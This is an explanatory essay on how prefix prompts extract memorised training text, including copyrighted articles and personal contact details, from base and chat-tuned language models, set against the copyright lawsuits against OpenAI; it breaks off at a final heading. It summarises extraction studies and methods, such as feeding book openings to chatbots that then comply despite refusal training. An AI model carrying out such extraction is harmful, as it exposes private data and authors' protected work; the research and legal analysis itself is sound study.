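# Prefix prompts and the extraction of memorised training text from aligned language models

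## Memorised text, refusals and the role of the opening passage

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are trained on enormous collections of text, mostly from the web and books. A trained model can write sentences that nobody has written before, but it can also reproduce some of its training texts, such as a well-known poem, a software licence or a stranger's email signature. Researchers call this memorisation. More precisely, a model has memorised a training text when its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) encode the text so fully that someone could recover a near-exact copy of a substantial part of it.

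The usual test for memorised text is a prefix prompt, which gives the model the opening of a known work to see whether it produces the rest. Companies train their chatbots to refuse some of these requests, but the chatbots sometimes comply anyway. Some argue that a model that produces the text must have contained it. Others reply that a person who supplies the opening and presses for the rest is responsible for much of the result, which is therefore poor evidence of what ordinary users receive.

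### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (32,000 tokens in Meta's first Llama models) comes next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, an essay on memorisation and copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2025) give the example of a model trained on fairy tales, which would probably give "time" the highest probability after "once upon a".

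The probabilities come from training. A new network's weights are random numbers and its output is noise. Training shows it examples over and over, measures how well it predicts them and shifts the weights slightly in whatever direction improves the prediction, a process that people sometimes compare, as the U.S. Copyright Office notes in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), to turning knobs and dials. For a text of n tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small is

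−log [ p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ],

where each factor is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. The expression reaches zero only if every factor is 1. So the ideal solution to the training problem, as Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, is to memorise the right next token for every opening in the training data. Developers want something else, a model that copes with text it has never met, and for most text that is roughly what they get.

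A language model can memorise some passages because they recur many times in its training data. Each time training passes over a passage, it slightly raises the probability of the true next token at every position. An ordinary passage gets few of these updates, and other texts that share its phrases push the weights in other directions. A passage that recurs often gets many more, so its true continuation can eventually become the most probable one at every step, if the model has been given enough of the passage to distinguish it from other texts. An opening of thirty words is usually enough to do this because it fits only one text, whereas three words fit thousands.

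The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier tokens. For a 50-token passage, this is about 0.61 if each token has probability 0.99, about 0.005 if each has probability 0.9, and less than one in a thousand trillion if each has probability 0.5. Small differences per token can therefore determine whether a passage appears on most attempts or almost never.

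*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) applied this calculation to the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* about the "careless people" Tom and Daisy. Given the first part of the sentence, the 30-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 had a probability of about 35% of producing the rest word for word, which works out at nearly 98% per token. Someone sampling from this model would need about three attempts on average to get the rest of the sentence, compared with more than 62 for Microsoft's Phi 4.

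These figures assume that the software draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. In greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token instead. A passage whose true tokens all have probability 0.9 then comes out whole every time, because each true token is the most probable one. The same model can therefore reproduce the same passage once in two hundred attempts with random sampling and every time with greedy decoding. A report that a model "can" or "cannot" reproduce a text is incomplete unless it states how the tokens were chosen.

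### What counts as memorised

Memorisation is a property of a model's weights, whether or not anyone prompts the model. Extraction is deliberately causing a model to output memorised text. Regurgitation is any output of memorised text, so it includes every successful extraction as well as cases where the user was not trying to extract anything. For example, Carlini and colleagues found that at least one of the 1,000 samples OpenAI released with GPT-3 was a memorised training text.

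It is hard to tell from a transcript what the person writing the prompts intended, and the distinction between regurgitation and extraction has already mattered in court. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, showing that a model given between one sentence and several paragraphs from the start of one of its articles would continue for hundreds of words with only scattered differences from the original. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that the newspaper alleged regurgitation and was strategically silent on whether it had written its prompts to obtain copies. If it had, the same outputs would also be extraction.

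Many outputs that people loosely call memorised fall outside the definition. Carlini and colleagues mention that GPT-2, given a San Francisco street address, supplied a correct zip code for the city, which is knowledge of a fact and doesn't involve any particular text. Cooper and Grimmelmann give the example of an AI-generated picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is recognisable, but the training data contained no such picture to copy. A plot summary or a pastiche of a novelist's style is also excluded because it doesn't reproduce a particular passage.

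Text retrieved from the web can also be mistaken for memorised text. Many chatbots can search when a user asks a question, using a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software fetches documents and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. If the answer quotes a newspaper article, the words may have come from the fetched page, and the model's weights need not contain them. The law firm Sidley reports in *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny* that the Copyright Office regards retrieval as needing separate consideration from training. According to Mondaq's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position on Use of Works for AI Training*, the Office's remarks on memorisation concern copies that a model generates without having received the text in a prompt or other input.

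A Munich court made the same distinction when GEMA, the German music rights society, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. *Munich Court Finds Copyright Infringement of Song Lyrics Memorised by ChatGPT*, published on Mondaq, reports that under the court's approach, one can demonstrate memorisation by checking whether a model keeps giving the same or largely similar answer to simple prompts without searching online. Output collected with search switched on does not show whether the model memorised the text.

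Memorised text also remains extractable when a retrieved document precedes the opening. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested three open-weight models of seven or eight billion parameters on about 50,000 passages of web text. For each passage they computed the probability of the true next 32 tokens, first with the opening alone and then with a retrieved document before it. They counted a passage as extractable if that probability exceeded about one in nine million, a deliberately loose threshold. With 128-token openings, Llama 3 8B had 659 extractable passages from the opening alone and 672 when a related document preceded it. Of the passages extractable in either condition, 91% were extractable in both. With 32-token openings, the counts fell to 116 without the document and 95 with it, and the overlap fell to 72%. A retrieved document can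 suppress a weakly memorised passage, and occasionally makes one extractable that was not extractable from the opening alone, but it has little effect on strongly memorised passages.

### From GPT-2 to chatbots

A study by Carlini and colleagues, presented at a security conference in 2021, demonstrated what had until then been a theoretical worry. Many researchers had assumed that large models copy almost nothing, because on average the models predict their training text only slightly better than unseen text. The gap was only about 10% for GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. But a small average gap can hide individual passages that a model has memorised, so the team searched for them.

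"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (Carlini et al., 2021) generated several hundred thousand samples from GPT-2 and ranked them by signs of memorisation, such as GPT-2 giving the text a much higher probability than a smaller model did. The researchers picked 1,800 candidates from the top of the rankings, checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help, and confirmed 604 as memorised. Most were mundane text such as news headlines, error logs and licence terms. But 46 contained the names of individuals outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, which in half of these cases belonged to private individuals. One sample gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

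Openings already made a difference in this experiment. Samples that began with a snippet of web text, five to ten tokens long, yielded 273 memorised texts, against 191 for samples that began with no text. The team did not choose the snippets to match particular texts and did not know beforehand which memorised texts they would find. Most later work starts from a known text and checks whether the model returns the part that follows the opening.

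GPT-2 was a base model, meaning that it was trained only to predict the next token. A base model responds to a prompt by continuing it. When the prompt is the first half of a memorised passage, this is the same task the model performed in training, and it has not been trained to refuse.

To make a chatbot, developers train a base model further to follow instructions, keep up a conversational manner and refuse certain requests. The result is called an aligned model. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons why prompting with an opening passage works less well on an aligned model. One is formatting. A chat system wraps the user's words in a template, and the model starts writing only after a marker that opens its own turn. The model therefore continues from the opening passage plus the marker, a sequence that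 did not occur in the original text, rather than directly from the user's last word.

The other reason is that an aligned model has learned to reply to a user's incomplete sentence rather than continue it. It may comment on the sentence, answer a question it seems to raise, paraphrase what usually follows or decline. When Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT the start of a sentence about the BBC's staff numbers and asked it to continue, it replied that the information was incomplete. They later showed that the model had memorised the text.

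Across 50 million tokens of output from prompts of this sort, just 0.02% of ChatGPT's text belonged to long verbatim copies of web text. The figure was at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable OpenAI model that could be given plain text to continue. A different kind of prompt then drew more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT for about $200 in fees. The 0.02% therefore measured how the chatbot responds to openings, rather than how much memorised text remained in its weights after the extra training.

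Satvaty and colleagues tested the formatting change alone on several open models. Placing the opening inside a chat template substantially lowered measured memorisation in every model and at every length of opening, and by far more than any fetched document did, so they left templates out of their main measurements. Because the weights were identical in both conditions, this is about the cleanest evidence available that a low memorisation score in a chat window can result from the template.

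Alignment changes a model's weights as well as the format of its prompts. Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, asked pairs of base and aligned models for the surface areas of places. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B answered 88% of 100 questions correctly by completing a sentence. The aligned version answered 59% correctly through its chat interface and 58% with the same plain completion. The loss was only 8 percentage points in two of the other pairs, and recalling a number differs from reciting a page. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that an aligned model will behave like its base model once the chat format is removed.

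### Kinds of prefix prompt

The prefix prompts in the published literature fall into a few kinds, which differ in what surrounds the opening.

The simplest prefix prompt is the opening passage alone, with nothing before or after it. It suits base models, and researchers usually use it for measurement because they can compare the model's continuation directly with the real one. It requires a way to send the model raw text, which the ordinary interface of a commercial chatbot does not provide.

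With a chatbot, the natural approach is to supply the opening and ask the model to continue it. The result then depends on the company's policy as well as on what the model has memorised. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried this on four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a book's opening on request, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused. The researchers notified the providers and waited 90 days before publishing.

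The opening can also appear as a user's turn in a conversation, which the model has to answer. In practice, any request to a chatbot takes this form, but researchers with access to the weights can separate the effect of the instruction from that of the turn-taking. The turn-taking seems to matter more. When Satvaty and colleagues used 128-token openings preceded by an unrelated document, Llama 3 8B had 665 extractable passages without an added instruction and 673 with one. They caution that their instruction also changed the structure of the prompt, so the comparison is loose. The result is still consistent with the mechanism, because the continuation directly follows the opening when an instruction comes before both, whereas a change of speaker separates them.

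Extraction also depends on whether the person prompting the model already has the text and can use its true opening, or must guess. Nasr and colleagues compared true openings with random snippets on GPT-Neo 6B, an open base model. Of 5,010 sequences that the model reproduced when given their true openings, 1,799 also appeared in several hundred billion tokens generated from random snippets. Another 618 memorised sequences appeared only in the output from random snippets. True openings are therefore much more effective, but a test that relies on them alone will miss some memorised text.

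### Who has a stake in the answer

Authors and publishers worry that a model distributes their work, or that the model itself is an unlicensed copy of it. The Munich court accepted that copying had taken place. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, it regarded a comparison of the original lyrics with the output of a simple prompt as sufficient evidence, even though it did not know exactly what OpenAI had trained on. Ahmed and colleagues noted in January 2026 that the ruling was under appeal.

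Most people whose details end up in a web scrape don't know they are affected and are not part of any lawsuit. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) tested whether Pythia, a family of open models, would reproduce personal information from its training data. Given openings of 80 tokens, the 6.9-billion-parameter version reproduced 14% of IP addresses exactly but only about 3% of full phone numbers, though it got the area code right in nearly 20% of cases. Longer openings produced more, but the researchers called the memorisation "rampant" even with openings of ten tokens. Much of this information was already public, but that is a weaker defence than it sounds. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a person whose contact details GPT-2 reproduced. The person had posted them for people interested in a software project, but a chatbot might give them to a stranger who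 asked about something unrelated. Models trained on private correspondence would raise a plainer problem, because that text was never public.

Providers can address memorised text at several points, from the choice of training data to software that checks an answer before the user sees it. They also carry the legal risk. Cooper and colleagues point out that U.S. copyright law allows courts to order the destruction of infringing material, and a court that regarded a model as an infringing copy could order the model destroyed.

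Auditors, courts and regulators need tests that fit the question they are asking. Developers commonly publish the share of sampled training passages that a model completes exactly, and this average is usually small. But Cooper and colleagues found that a model may reproduce most of one novel and almost nothing of another, so an author learns very little about a particular book from the average. The auditor has to test that book on that model and report how the opening was presented.

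## The view that extraction shows the text is stored in the model

People who hold this view argue that if a model produces two hundred words of a newspaper article that were not in the prompt, the words must have come from the model, because there was no other source. Cooper and Grimmelmann, a computer scientist and a law professor, set out the argument in detail but take no position on how courts should decide the pending lawsuits.

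### From the output back to the weights

Cooper and Grimmelmann start from the fact that a model's weights take in information from the training texts only during training. Generating an answer uses the weights without changing them. So if an answer contains a near-exact copy of an article, the copying that made this possible happened before the user typed the prompt, perhaps years earlier. They therefore call regurgitation a symptom of memorisation, since the copied text is indirect evidence of what the model had memorised.

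On this account, an adversarial user doesn't cause the memorisation any more than an innocent one does. The economist Tyler Cowen had mocked the idea that outputs of this kind show infringement by the model, writing that a toothpick would infringe copyright too, because someone who measured it precisely enough and translated the measurement into English could find that day's *New York Times* in it. The reply is that the measuring instructions would have to contain the article. A toothpick yields any text if the instructions are suitable, so it contributes nothing, but most texts cannot be extracted from a language model, however cleverly someone prompts it. The newspaper's examples support this view because ChatGPT continued with words that were in the article but not in the prompt.

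A rough calculation shows that a prompt alone is very unlikely to make a model reproduce a long passage it has never seen. Two hundred words are about 270 tokens. If a model that had never seen the article gave each correct next token a probability of one half, which is generous, the probability of the whole continuation would be 0.5²⁷⁰, or about one in 10⁸¹. Allowing for a handful of changed words raises the probability enormously, but it is still negligible.

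The argument covers only words that the user did not supply. Cooper and Grimmelmann gave ChatGPT the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series and asked it to repeat the text. It did so, and it repeated a parody they had just made up equally accurately. The output is therefore not evidence that the monologue is in the weights, though it may well be.

Cooper and Grimmelmann also distinguish between whether a model has memorised a text and whether anyone knows that it has. On their account, when Nasr and colleagues extracted thousands of passages from ChatGPT, they discovered memorisation that already existed. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to the papyrus scrolls that Vesuvius buried in 79 CE, which carried their text for centuries before scanning and machine learning made some of it legible. The distinction seems right, but it means that one successful extraction can show that a model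 has memorised a passage, while no number of failures can show that it has not. Cooper and Grimmelmann accept this and expect courts to deal with it as they do with other uncertain facts, through burdens of proof and expert evidence.

### The complaint and Exhibit J

The *New York Times* made the same inference in its complaint of December 2023. In one example, GPT-4 continued an investigation into the loans that had ruined many of the city's taxi drivers. The output follows the article closely for about 200 words. It drops "signature" before "yellow cabs" and replaces "priorities" with "key initiatives". It also skips a sentence about Mayor Bill de Blasio and the next paragraph, about the $855 million the city made from taxi permits, then matches the original again almost word for word. Exhibit J to the complaint presents outputs of this kind.

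The newspaper concluded from such outputs that the models' parameters "encode retrievable copies of many of those training works". Cooper and Grimmelmann think this claim is part of the newspaper's basis for asking the court to order the GPT models destroyed. If copying happened only when a user typed a prompt, destroying the model would be a strange remedy, since OpenAI could block the outputs instead.

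The two sides are still arguing about how the newspaper made the exhibit. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026), OpenAI asked in March for the prompts and outputs behind it and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it. On the storage view, the answers could not discredit the exhibit, because a long continuation that the prompt did not contain is evidence of memorisation however many attempts it took. The answers would still be useful, because nobody can estimate how often a typical attempt succeeds from a collection that leaves out the failures.

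A judge has accepted a modest version of the inference. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and Mashable, accused OpenAI of distributing copies of its articles without their copyright information. OpenAI objected that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers or experts had obtained such copies. In *Opinion & Order*, Judge Sidney Stein (2025) refused to dismiss the claim. Ziff Davis alleged that it had got ChatGPT to produce the copies, and Stein reasoned that this established ChatGPT's "capacity" to do so, which made it plausible that other people had received them too. He had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true, so he decided only that the claim could go ahead.

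### The 2026 briefs

In September 2026 the authors and the news publishers each asked Stein to rule in their favour without a trial. The authors, who include George R.R. Martin, John Grisham and Jonathan Franzen, made their case in the Class Plaintiffs' *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026). It covers 194 works and seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. They say both sides accept that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, works by guess-and-check. They also quote an OpenAI presentation, according to which the training objective made the company's "models want to regurgitate" their training text. A model need not want anything, but memorising a text does serve the training objective.

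The authors also say that training encodes the "expressive elements" of their books, such as syntax, sentence structure, and the choice and order of words. This claim covers more than memorisation, because a model could learn a novelist's syntax from fifty books and still be unable to reproduce a page of any of them. Extraction is good evidence that the weights encode the exact wording of a particular passage, but it provides little evidence about style.

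The Class Plaintiffs also assert that the models reproduce their books to end users, but the public version of the brief redacts nearly everything under that heading. The Authors Guild (2026), itself a plaintiff, says in its announcement of the motion that anyone in the world can get the models to regurgitate the works with simple prompts. The public brief doesn't contain the evidence needed to settle whether this is true. If it is, whether a user is adversarial would hardly matter.

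The authors' motion could succeed even if nobody had ever extracted a page. They seek judgment on three acts of copying, none of which requires the finished model to contain a book: downloading the books from pirate sites, duplicating them during training, and distributing them. The claim that the model encodes the books is relevant to fair use, the American defence that excuses some unlicensed copying. The authors use this claim to argue that OpenAI exploited their protected expression, which would make the defence harder to sustain than if training had drawn only on facts and ideas.

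The news publishers also seem to rely less on extraction now, judging by PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026). In their brief, they claim copying at five stages, including training and outputs. For now they are pursuing the claim about outputs only against Microsoft, because they say the one against OpenAI must wait for a ruling on their request for sanctions. In that request, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. To identify copied articles, the *Times* and the *Daily News* group compare their originals with the defendants' copies. They ask for judgment where at least 80% of an article's three-word sequences appear in the copy and the two share a run of 16 words. Neither side had won a ruling by 23 October, when the publishers filed their opposition to the defendants'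 motions, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

### The dispute over the word "store"

AI companies object that this argument misdescribes training. OpenAI says that pretraining adjusts a model's parameters and stores no particular excerpt. Anthropic argued in a lawsuit over song lyrics that training finds statistical correlations and represents them as numbers. Cooper and Grimmelmann quote the passage: "Those parameters are what the model stores—not the texts of the training data."

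Supporters of this view reply that a file is also a list of numbers. Nobody can see a photograph by reading the bytes of a JPEG or examining the chip that holds them, yet people say without confusion that the chip stores the photograph, because a computer can recover it. The US Supreme Court faced a similar question in 1908, when it held that a player-piano roll was not a copy of the music because it was part of a machine and nobody read it like a score. Congress gave composers rights over such rolls the next year. Under the present Copyright Act, a copy is any material object from which someone can perceive or reproduce a work, with a machine's help if necessary.

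Describing what a model learns as correlations doesn't rule out stored text either. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that "regarded" following "widely" in the first sentence of a Douglas Adams novel is a very specific pattern. A model that learns enough patterns like this has learned the novel.

A better version of the objection is that models and disks organise information differently. A disk keeps each file in its own place, with an index, and a user can decode a JPEG just by choosing the file. In a model, any one weight may contribute to thousands of texts, and no list exists of what the model has memorised or which prompts would produce it. Cooper and Grimmelmann concede all this, but answer that the legal test depends on what someone can get out of an object, whatever its internal arrangement.

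A lawyer might still say that a model is more like a mould than a copy, since the Copyright Act lists moulds, negatives and master tapes separately from copies when it describes what a court may impound. Proponents of the storage view reply that a master tape is also a copy of the song. Even if a court classed the model as a mould, a mould contains the shape of the thing it makes, so the claim that the model stores the text would still hold.

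Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "store" means. Both sides accept that training adjusts a model's numerical parameters, and neither expects to find an article written out in them. Models do not keep their training texts in an identifiable place, but they can be said to store some of them in the sense that someone can recover the text, and only testing can show which ones.

### Text that comes out sometimes, or in part

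On this view, a model that reproduces a passage on only one attempt in ten still stores that passage. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare it to a jukebox that plays the chosen record only half the time but still contains it. Switching from random sampling to greedy decoding may change how often a passage appears, but it does not change the model's weights.

The comparison needs a lower limit, however. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.001, that chance is 63% for a thousand attempts and 95% for three thousand. Given enough attempts, even a very unlikely output will probably appear. Software that has memorised nothing and chooses tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 would still produce a given 50-token passage with a probability of about one in 10²²⁵.

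Cooper and Grimmelmann therefore require a probability high enough to rule out coincidence, but do not give a number. They cite an experiment in which researchers needed far more attempts to obtain text the model had not trained on than text it had, which suggests that a threshold can clearly separate the two. They also expect courts to set different thresholds for different purposes. Whether ordinary prompts yield copied text 5% or 50% of the time could affect fair use and damages even if the model has memorised the text in both cases.

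Partial recovery is a more serious difficulty because it limits what an extraction proves. The taxi output is good evidence that GPT-4's weights encoded the passages on both sides of the gap, but it doesn't show whether they also encoded the paragraph that GPT-4 skipped. Copying part of a work can infringe copyright, so the missing paragraph does not give OpenAI a defence. But the newspaper's phrase "retrievable copies" suggests whole articles, and the example only supports a claim about long passages. It also doesn't show that the model stores articles that nobody has extracted. PPC Land reports that, by OpenAI's account, the plaintiffs' own experiments recovered even a part of fewer than 2.6% of the works in the case.

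### What the view predicts about refusals and filters

If memorisation is a property of the weights, an output filter cannot reduce it, because the filter only checks a finished response and blocks it if it matches protected text. If the filter were switched off, the model should output the text exactly as often as before. Cooper and Grimmelmann offer Google Books as an imperfect analogy. Google permanently withholds one page in ten from its search results but keeps scans of every page in its database. They add that American courts have often treated text that a computer system holds but never shows to users as fair use. Someone who holds the storage view can therefore agree that a good filter helps a company in court.

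Refusal training is a harder case for the storage view because it changes the weights, so it could in principle remove a text. But it rewards the model for declining a request, which the model can do without losing the passage requested. People who hold the storage view should therefore expect memorised passages to survive in many aligned models and to reappear when a refusal fails, as Ahmed and colleagues reported for books in January 2026.

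A refusal alone cannot test this prediction, because a model could refuse whether or not it still stores the passage. Someone with access to the weights could compare the probability the model assigns to the true continuation before and after refusal training. If that probability fell to the level of a similar model that had never trained on the text, the prediction would be wrong for that text.

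## The view that forced extraction says little about ordinary use

Someone can accept that a model's weights encode some training texts and still think that extracting them proves little of importance. On this view, the text that chatbot users receive in ordinary use is what matters, and output that a tester worked hard to obtain is poor evidence of it. OpenAI has defended itself this way since early 2024, and the law professor Matthew Sag has since made the argument more carefully.

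### From the "rare bug" to the 2026 briefs

OpenAI first responded to the *New York Times* lawsuit on 8 January 2024, twelve days after it was filed, in a post titled *OpenAI and Journalism*. The post called regurgitation "a rare bug that we are working to drive to zero" (OpenAI, 2024). It described memorisation as a failure of the learning process that is more common when a text appears on many websites. OpenAI said the articles in the complaint were years old and had spread to several other sites. It also accused the newspaper of manipulating its prompts, often by including long excerpts. The company said that even these prompts did not usually make the model regurgitate text, so the *Times* had either told the model to do so or picked its examples from many attempts.

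OpenAI was talking about what users get from ChatGPT, but the newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, focused his reply on how the company had made it. According to Fortune (2024), he said OpenAI had conceded in the post that it used the newspaper's work to build ChatGPT.

Seven weeks later, OpenAI made its case more harshly in a motion to dismiss parts of the lawsuit. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024) quotes the accusation that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" ChatGPT. OpenAI said this person had needed tens of thousands of attempts, deceptive prompts that exploited a bug, and portions of the articles. It added, "Normal people do not use OpenAI's products in this way." Columbia Journalism Review reported that the motion also said nobody could ordinarily use ChatGPT to "serve up Times articles at will". These arguments probably helped OpenAI's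 public case more than its legal one. The motion challenged the main infringement claim only for copying more than three years old, and challenged three other claims on grounds such as a failure to allege that OpenAI knew of specific infringements.

In September 2026, OpenAI gave a fuller explanation of why memorisation should be exceptional when it asked Judge Stein to rule in its favour without a trial. In its brief against the book authors, OpenAI (2026) says that it periodically tests a model during training on text it has held back, and judges the training mainly by the model's error on that text, called test loss. It compares the training text to a student's practice papers and the held-back text to the real exam. On this account, a model memorises a passage only when the passage recurs so often that the model treats it like an idiom, which OpenAI calls a "highly atypical scenario".

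This is a fair description of what a developer wants from training, but a good test loss cannot rule out memorisation. A student who understands the subject may also know some practice answers by heart, and an exam with new questions would not reveal it. GPT-2 had a good average test loss even though it had memorised hundreds of passages.

In its brief against the news publishers, *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), OpenAI also argues that people do not use ChatGPT to reproduce old news articles and that its models are trained to refuse such requests. More than 95% of the *Times* articles in the case predate OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981. The works in the suit include sports results from July 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, which few people would probably ask a chatbot to recite.

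The same brief compares ChatGPT with Google Books, which a federal appeals court held to be fair use in 2015 even though it shows users snippets of copyrighted books. The plaintiffs' experts in that case extracted 16% of a book. The news publishers' experts got text from only a few articles, and from those they obtained less than 4.4% of the text on average. OpenAI adds that Google displayed its snippets on purpose, whereas ChatGPT is designed not to display protected text. The comparison helps OpenAI, but with an average of 4.4%, some individual articles could still have come out nearly whole. OpenAI repeated its claim of rarity in October, when it opposed the publishers' motion, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

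### Sag's argument from realistic conditions

When American courts decide whether copying was fair use, they consider, among other things, whether it was transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose rather than merely replacing the original. Sag, who has written about technologies that depend on copying since 2009, argues that whether training was transformative should depend on what a model produces under realistic conditions. His amicus brief of 29 October 2026, a submission from someone outside the case, makes this argument but formally supports neither side. Stein approved the filing of 56 such briefs on 6 November, as Hendrix (2026) reports in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

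In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag says that memorisation is very small in percentage terms but may not be small in absolute terms, and gives 0.001% of trillions of tokens as an illustration. For a training set of ten trillion tokens, that would be 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, the length of 750 novels of 100,000 words each. He considers this mostly irrelevant to fair use. A memorised passage that the model never outputs doesn't compete with the book it came from. For Sag, the question is "whether models ordinarily reproduce protected expression", and neither "what secrets the model might be keeping to itself" nor what determined researchers can extract changes the answer.

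He also objects to generalising from one memorised text to the rest. The plaintiffs' expert in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an earlier case about books, had likened training to compressing a file. Sag, in *The Fallacy of Compression*, answers that an MP3 encoder discards the same kinds of information from every recording, so anyone who knows the format knows roughly what it keeps. Memorisation is uneven and hard to predict. In *Copyright's Jagged Frontier*, Sag (2026) accepts that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, but notes that most models memorise little of most books. This is a problem for publishers who want to generalise from a few hundred examples to millions of articles.

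Sag thinks outputs can still count against training. The US Justice Department told Stein in September that courts should analyse training and outputs entirely separately, which Sag found "a little bit too categorical". He imagines a developer who trains a model only on the Harry Potter novels and releases a system that reliably produces close imitations of them. He says it would be very artificial to claim that these outputs reveal nothing about the copying that went into the model. He doesn't think any transformative-use argument could justify the training if a model produced infringing text in very large volumes in ordinary operation.

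Sag helpfully says what kind of evidence would defeat his position, but not how much of it a court would need. The threshold could fall anywhere between a handful of copies in millions of conversations and a model that routinely reproduces Harry Potter. His argument also concerns American fair use, and courts elsewhere may care more about the model itself. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) cites the Munich ruling on song lyrics as relying heavily on findings from computer science.

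### Rare, abnormal, or already in the user's hands

OpenAI's 2024 arguments combined three claims: that extraction is rare, that it needs abnormal prompting, and that a user who supplies the opening of a text already has the text. Any one of these could be true without the others. For example, extraction could be rare even if a plain request worked well, because hardly anyone made that request. It could also require a jailbreak and still become common if the jailbreak spread widely.

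If extraction is rare among users, few people receive copies, which limits the sales a publisher can lose to them. It also supports Sag's account of what the product is for. But rarity among users does not measure what the model stores. Leaving aside copies that nobody asked for, the share of conversations containing a copy is

q × r,

where q is the share of conversations in which a user requests a memorised passage and r is the share of those requests that succeed. OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' articles in 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or about one in 830,000. A model that recited the text every time would produce this result if one conversation in 830,000 asked for it. So would a model that complied once in a thousand requests, if one conversation in 830 asked. The logs alone cannot distinguish between these cases. OpenAI's argument about demand makes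 the problem worse, because if almost nobody asks for old articles, the share of copies will be tiny however readily the model recites them.

OpenAI does have evidence that avoids this difficulty. Its expert submitted prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no regurgitation in more than 68,000 outputs. If the outputs had been independent, this result would make a true rate above about one in 23,000 unlikely. They were not independent, since each article accounted for nearly a hundred of them, but the result is still good evidence that asking about an article doesn't normally return its text. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when a user types in the first paragraph and asks for the second.

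The publishers also dispute the sample of conversations. In *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026*, The New York Times asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample, alleging that the company had failed to preserve its output logs.

If the second claim is right and extraction needs abnormal prompting, ordinary users are unlikely to come across copies by accident, and some responsibility shifts to the people who set out to obtain them. In Sag's reading of the American cases, who is liable for a copy depends on what a company could foresee and whether it took reasonable precautions. A company could then argue that nobody had foreseen a strange new attack, though this defence gets weaker once someone has published the attack. The need for abnormal prompting would not show that the copied words came from the prompt.

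The prompting described as "abnormal" ranges from specialist testing to simple requests. According to OpenAI, the experts for the *Times*, the Daily News papers and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts, some of them on models the public cannot use, and relied on configurations unavailable in the consumer version of ChatGPT. Few readers could do that, but anyone can paste in a paragraph and ask for more. The *Times* said in March 2024 that the first few words or sentences of an article were enough to make GPT-4 produce memorised stories, as Bloomberg Law reported in *New York Times Refutes OpenAI's Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024). This seems to contradict OpenAI's "tens of thousands of attempts", but both could be true if the newspaper tried many articles and a short opening worked for only some of them. The prompts behind Exhibit J would help to settle this. The claim that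 extraction takes abnormal prompting is already false for some other products, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the openings of books on a plain request in 2025.

The third claim matters most for lost sales. If the user already has the whole article, a copy from ChatGPT doesn't replace a sale. The newspaper's own testers and nearly every researcher in the field have the whole article, because they need the original to check whether an output is accurate. But other users may have only the opening. News sites often show the first paragraph to people who don't subscribe, and booksellers offer free previews. A reader could prompt the model with that opening and, if the model had memorised the rest and complied, receive the part that the publisher charges for.

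How serious this is depends on how much text the model returns. The authors' expert relied almost exclusively on prompts containing passages from the books, according to OpenAI, and the longest continuous span he obtained was 1,899 words of *A Game of Thrones*. OpenAI points out that this is only 0.62% of the novel, and nobody would accept it as a substitute. But many news articles are shorter than 1,899 words, so a span of that length could replace one completely. The publishers' experts obtained far shorter spans on average.

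OpenAI separately observed that the *Times* articles were already on other websites, where a user could find the text. This weakens the case for lost sales but does not show that those websites had permission to publish the articles. Neither argument does much to reassure someone whose personal details a model has memorised, because a stranger may know the name that precedes an address without knowing the address.

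### Refusals and filters as part of the product

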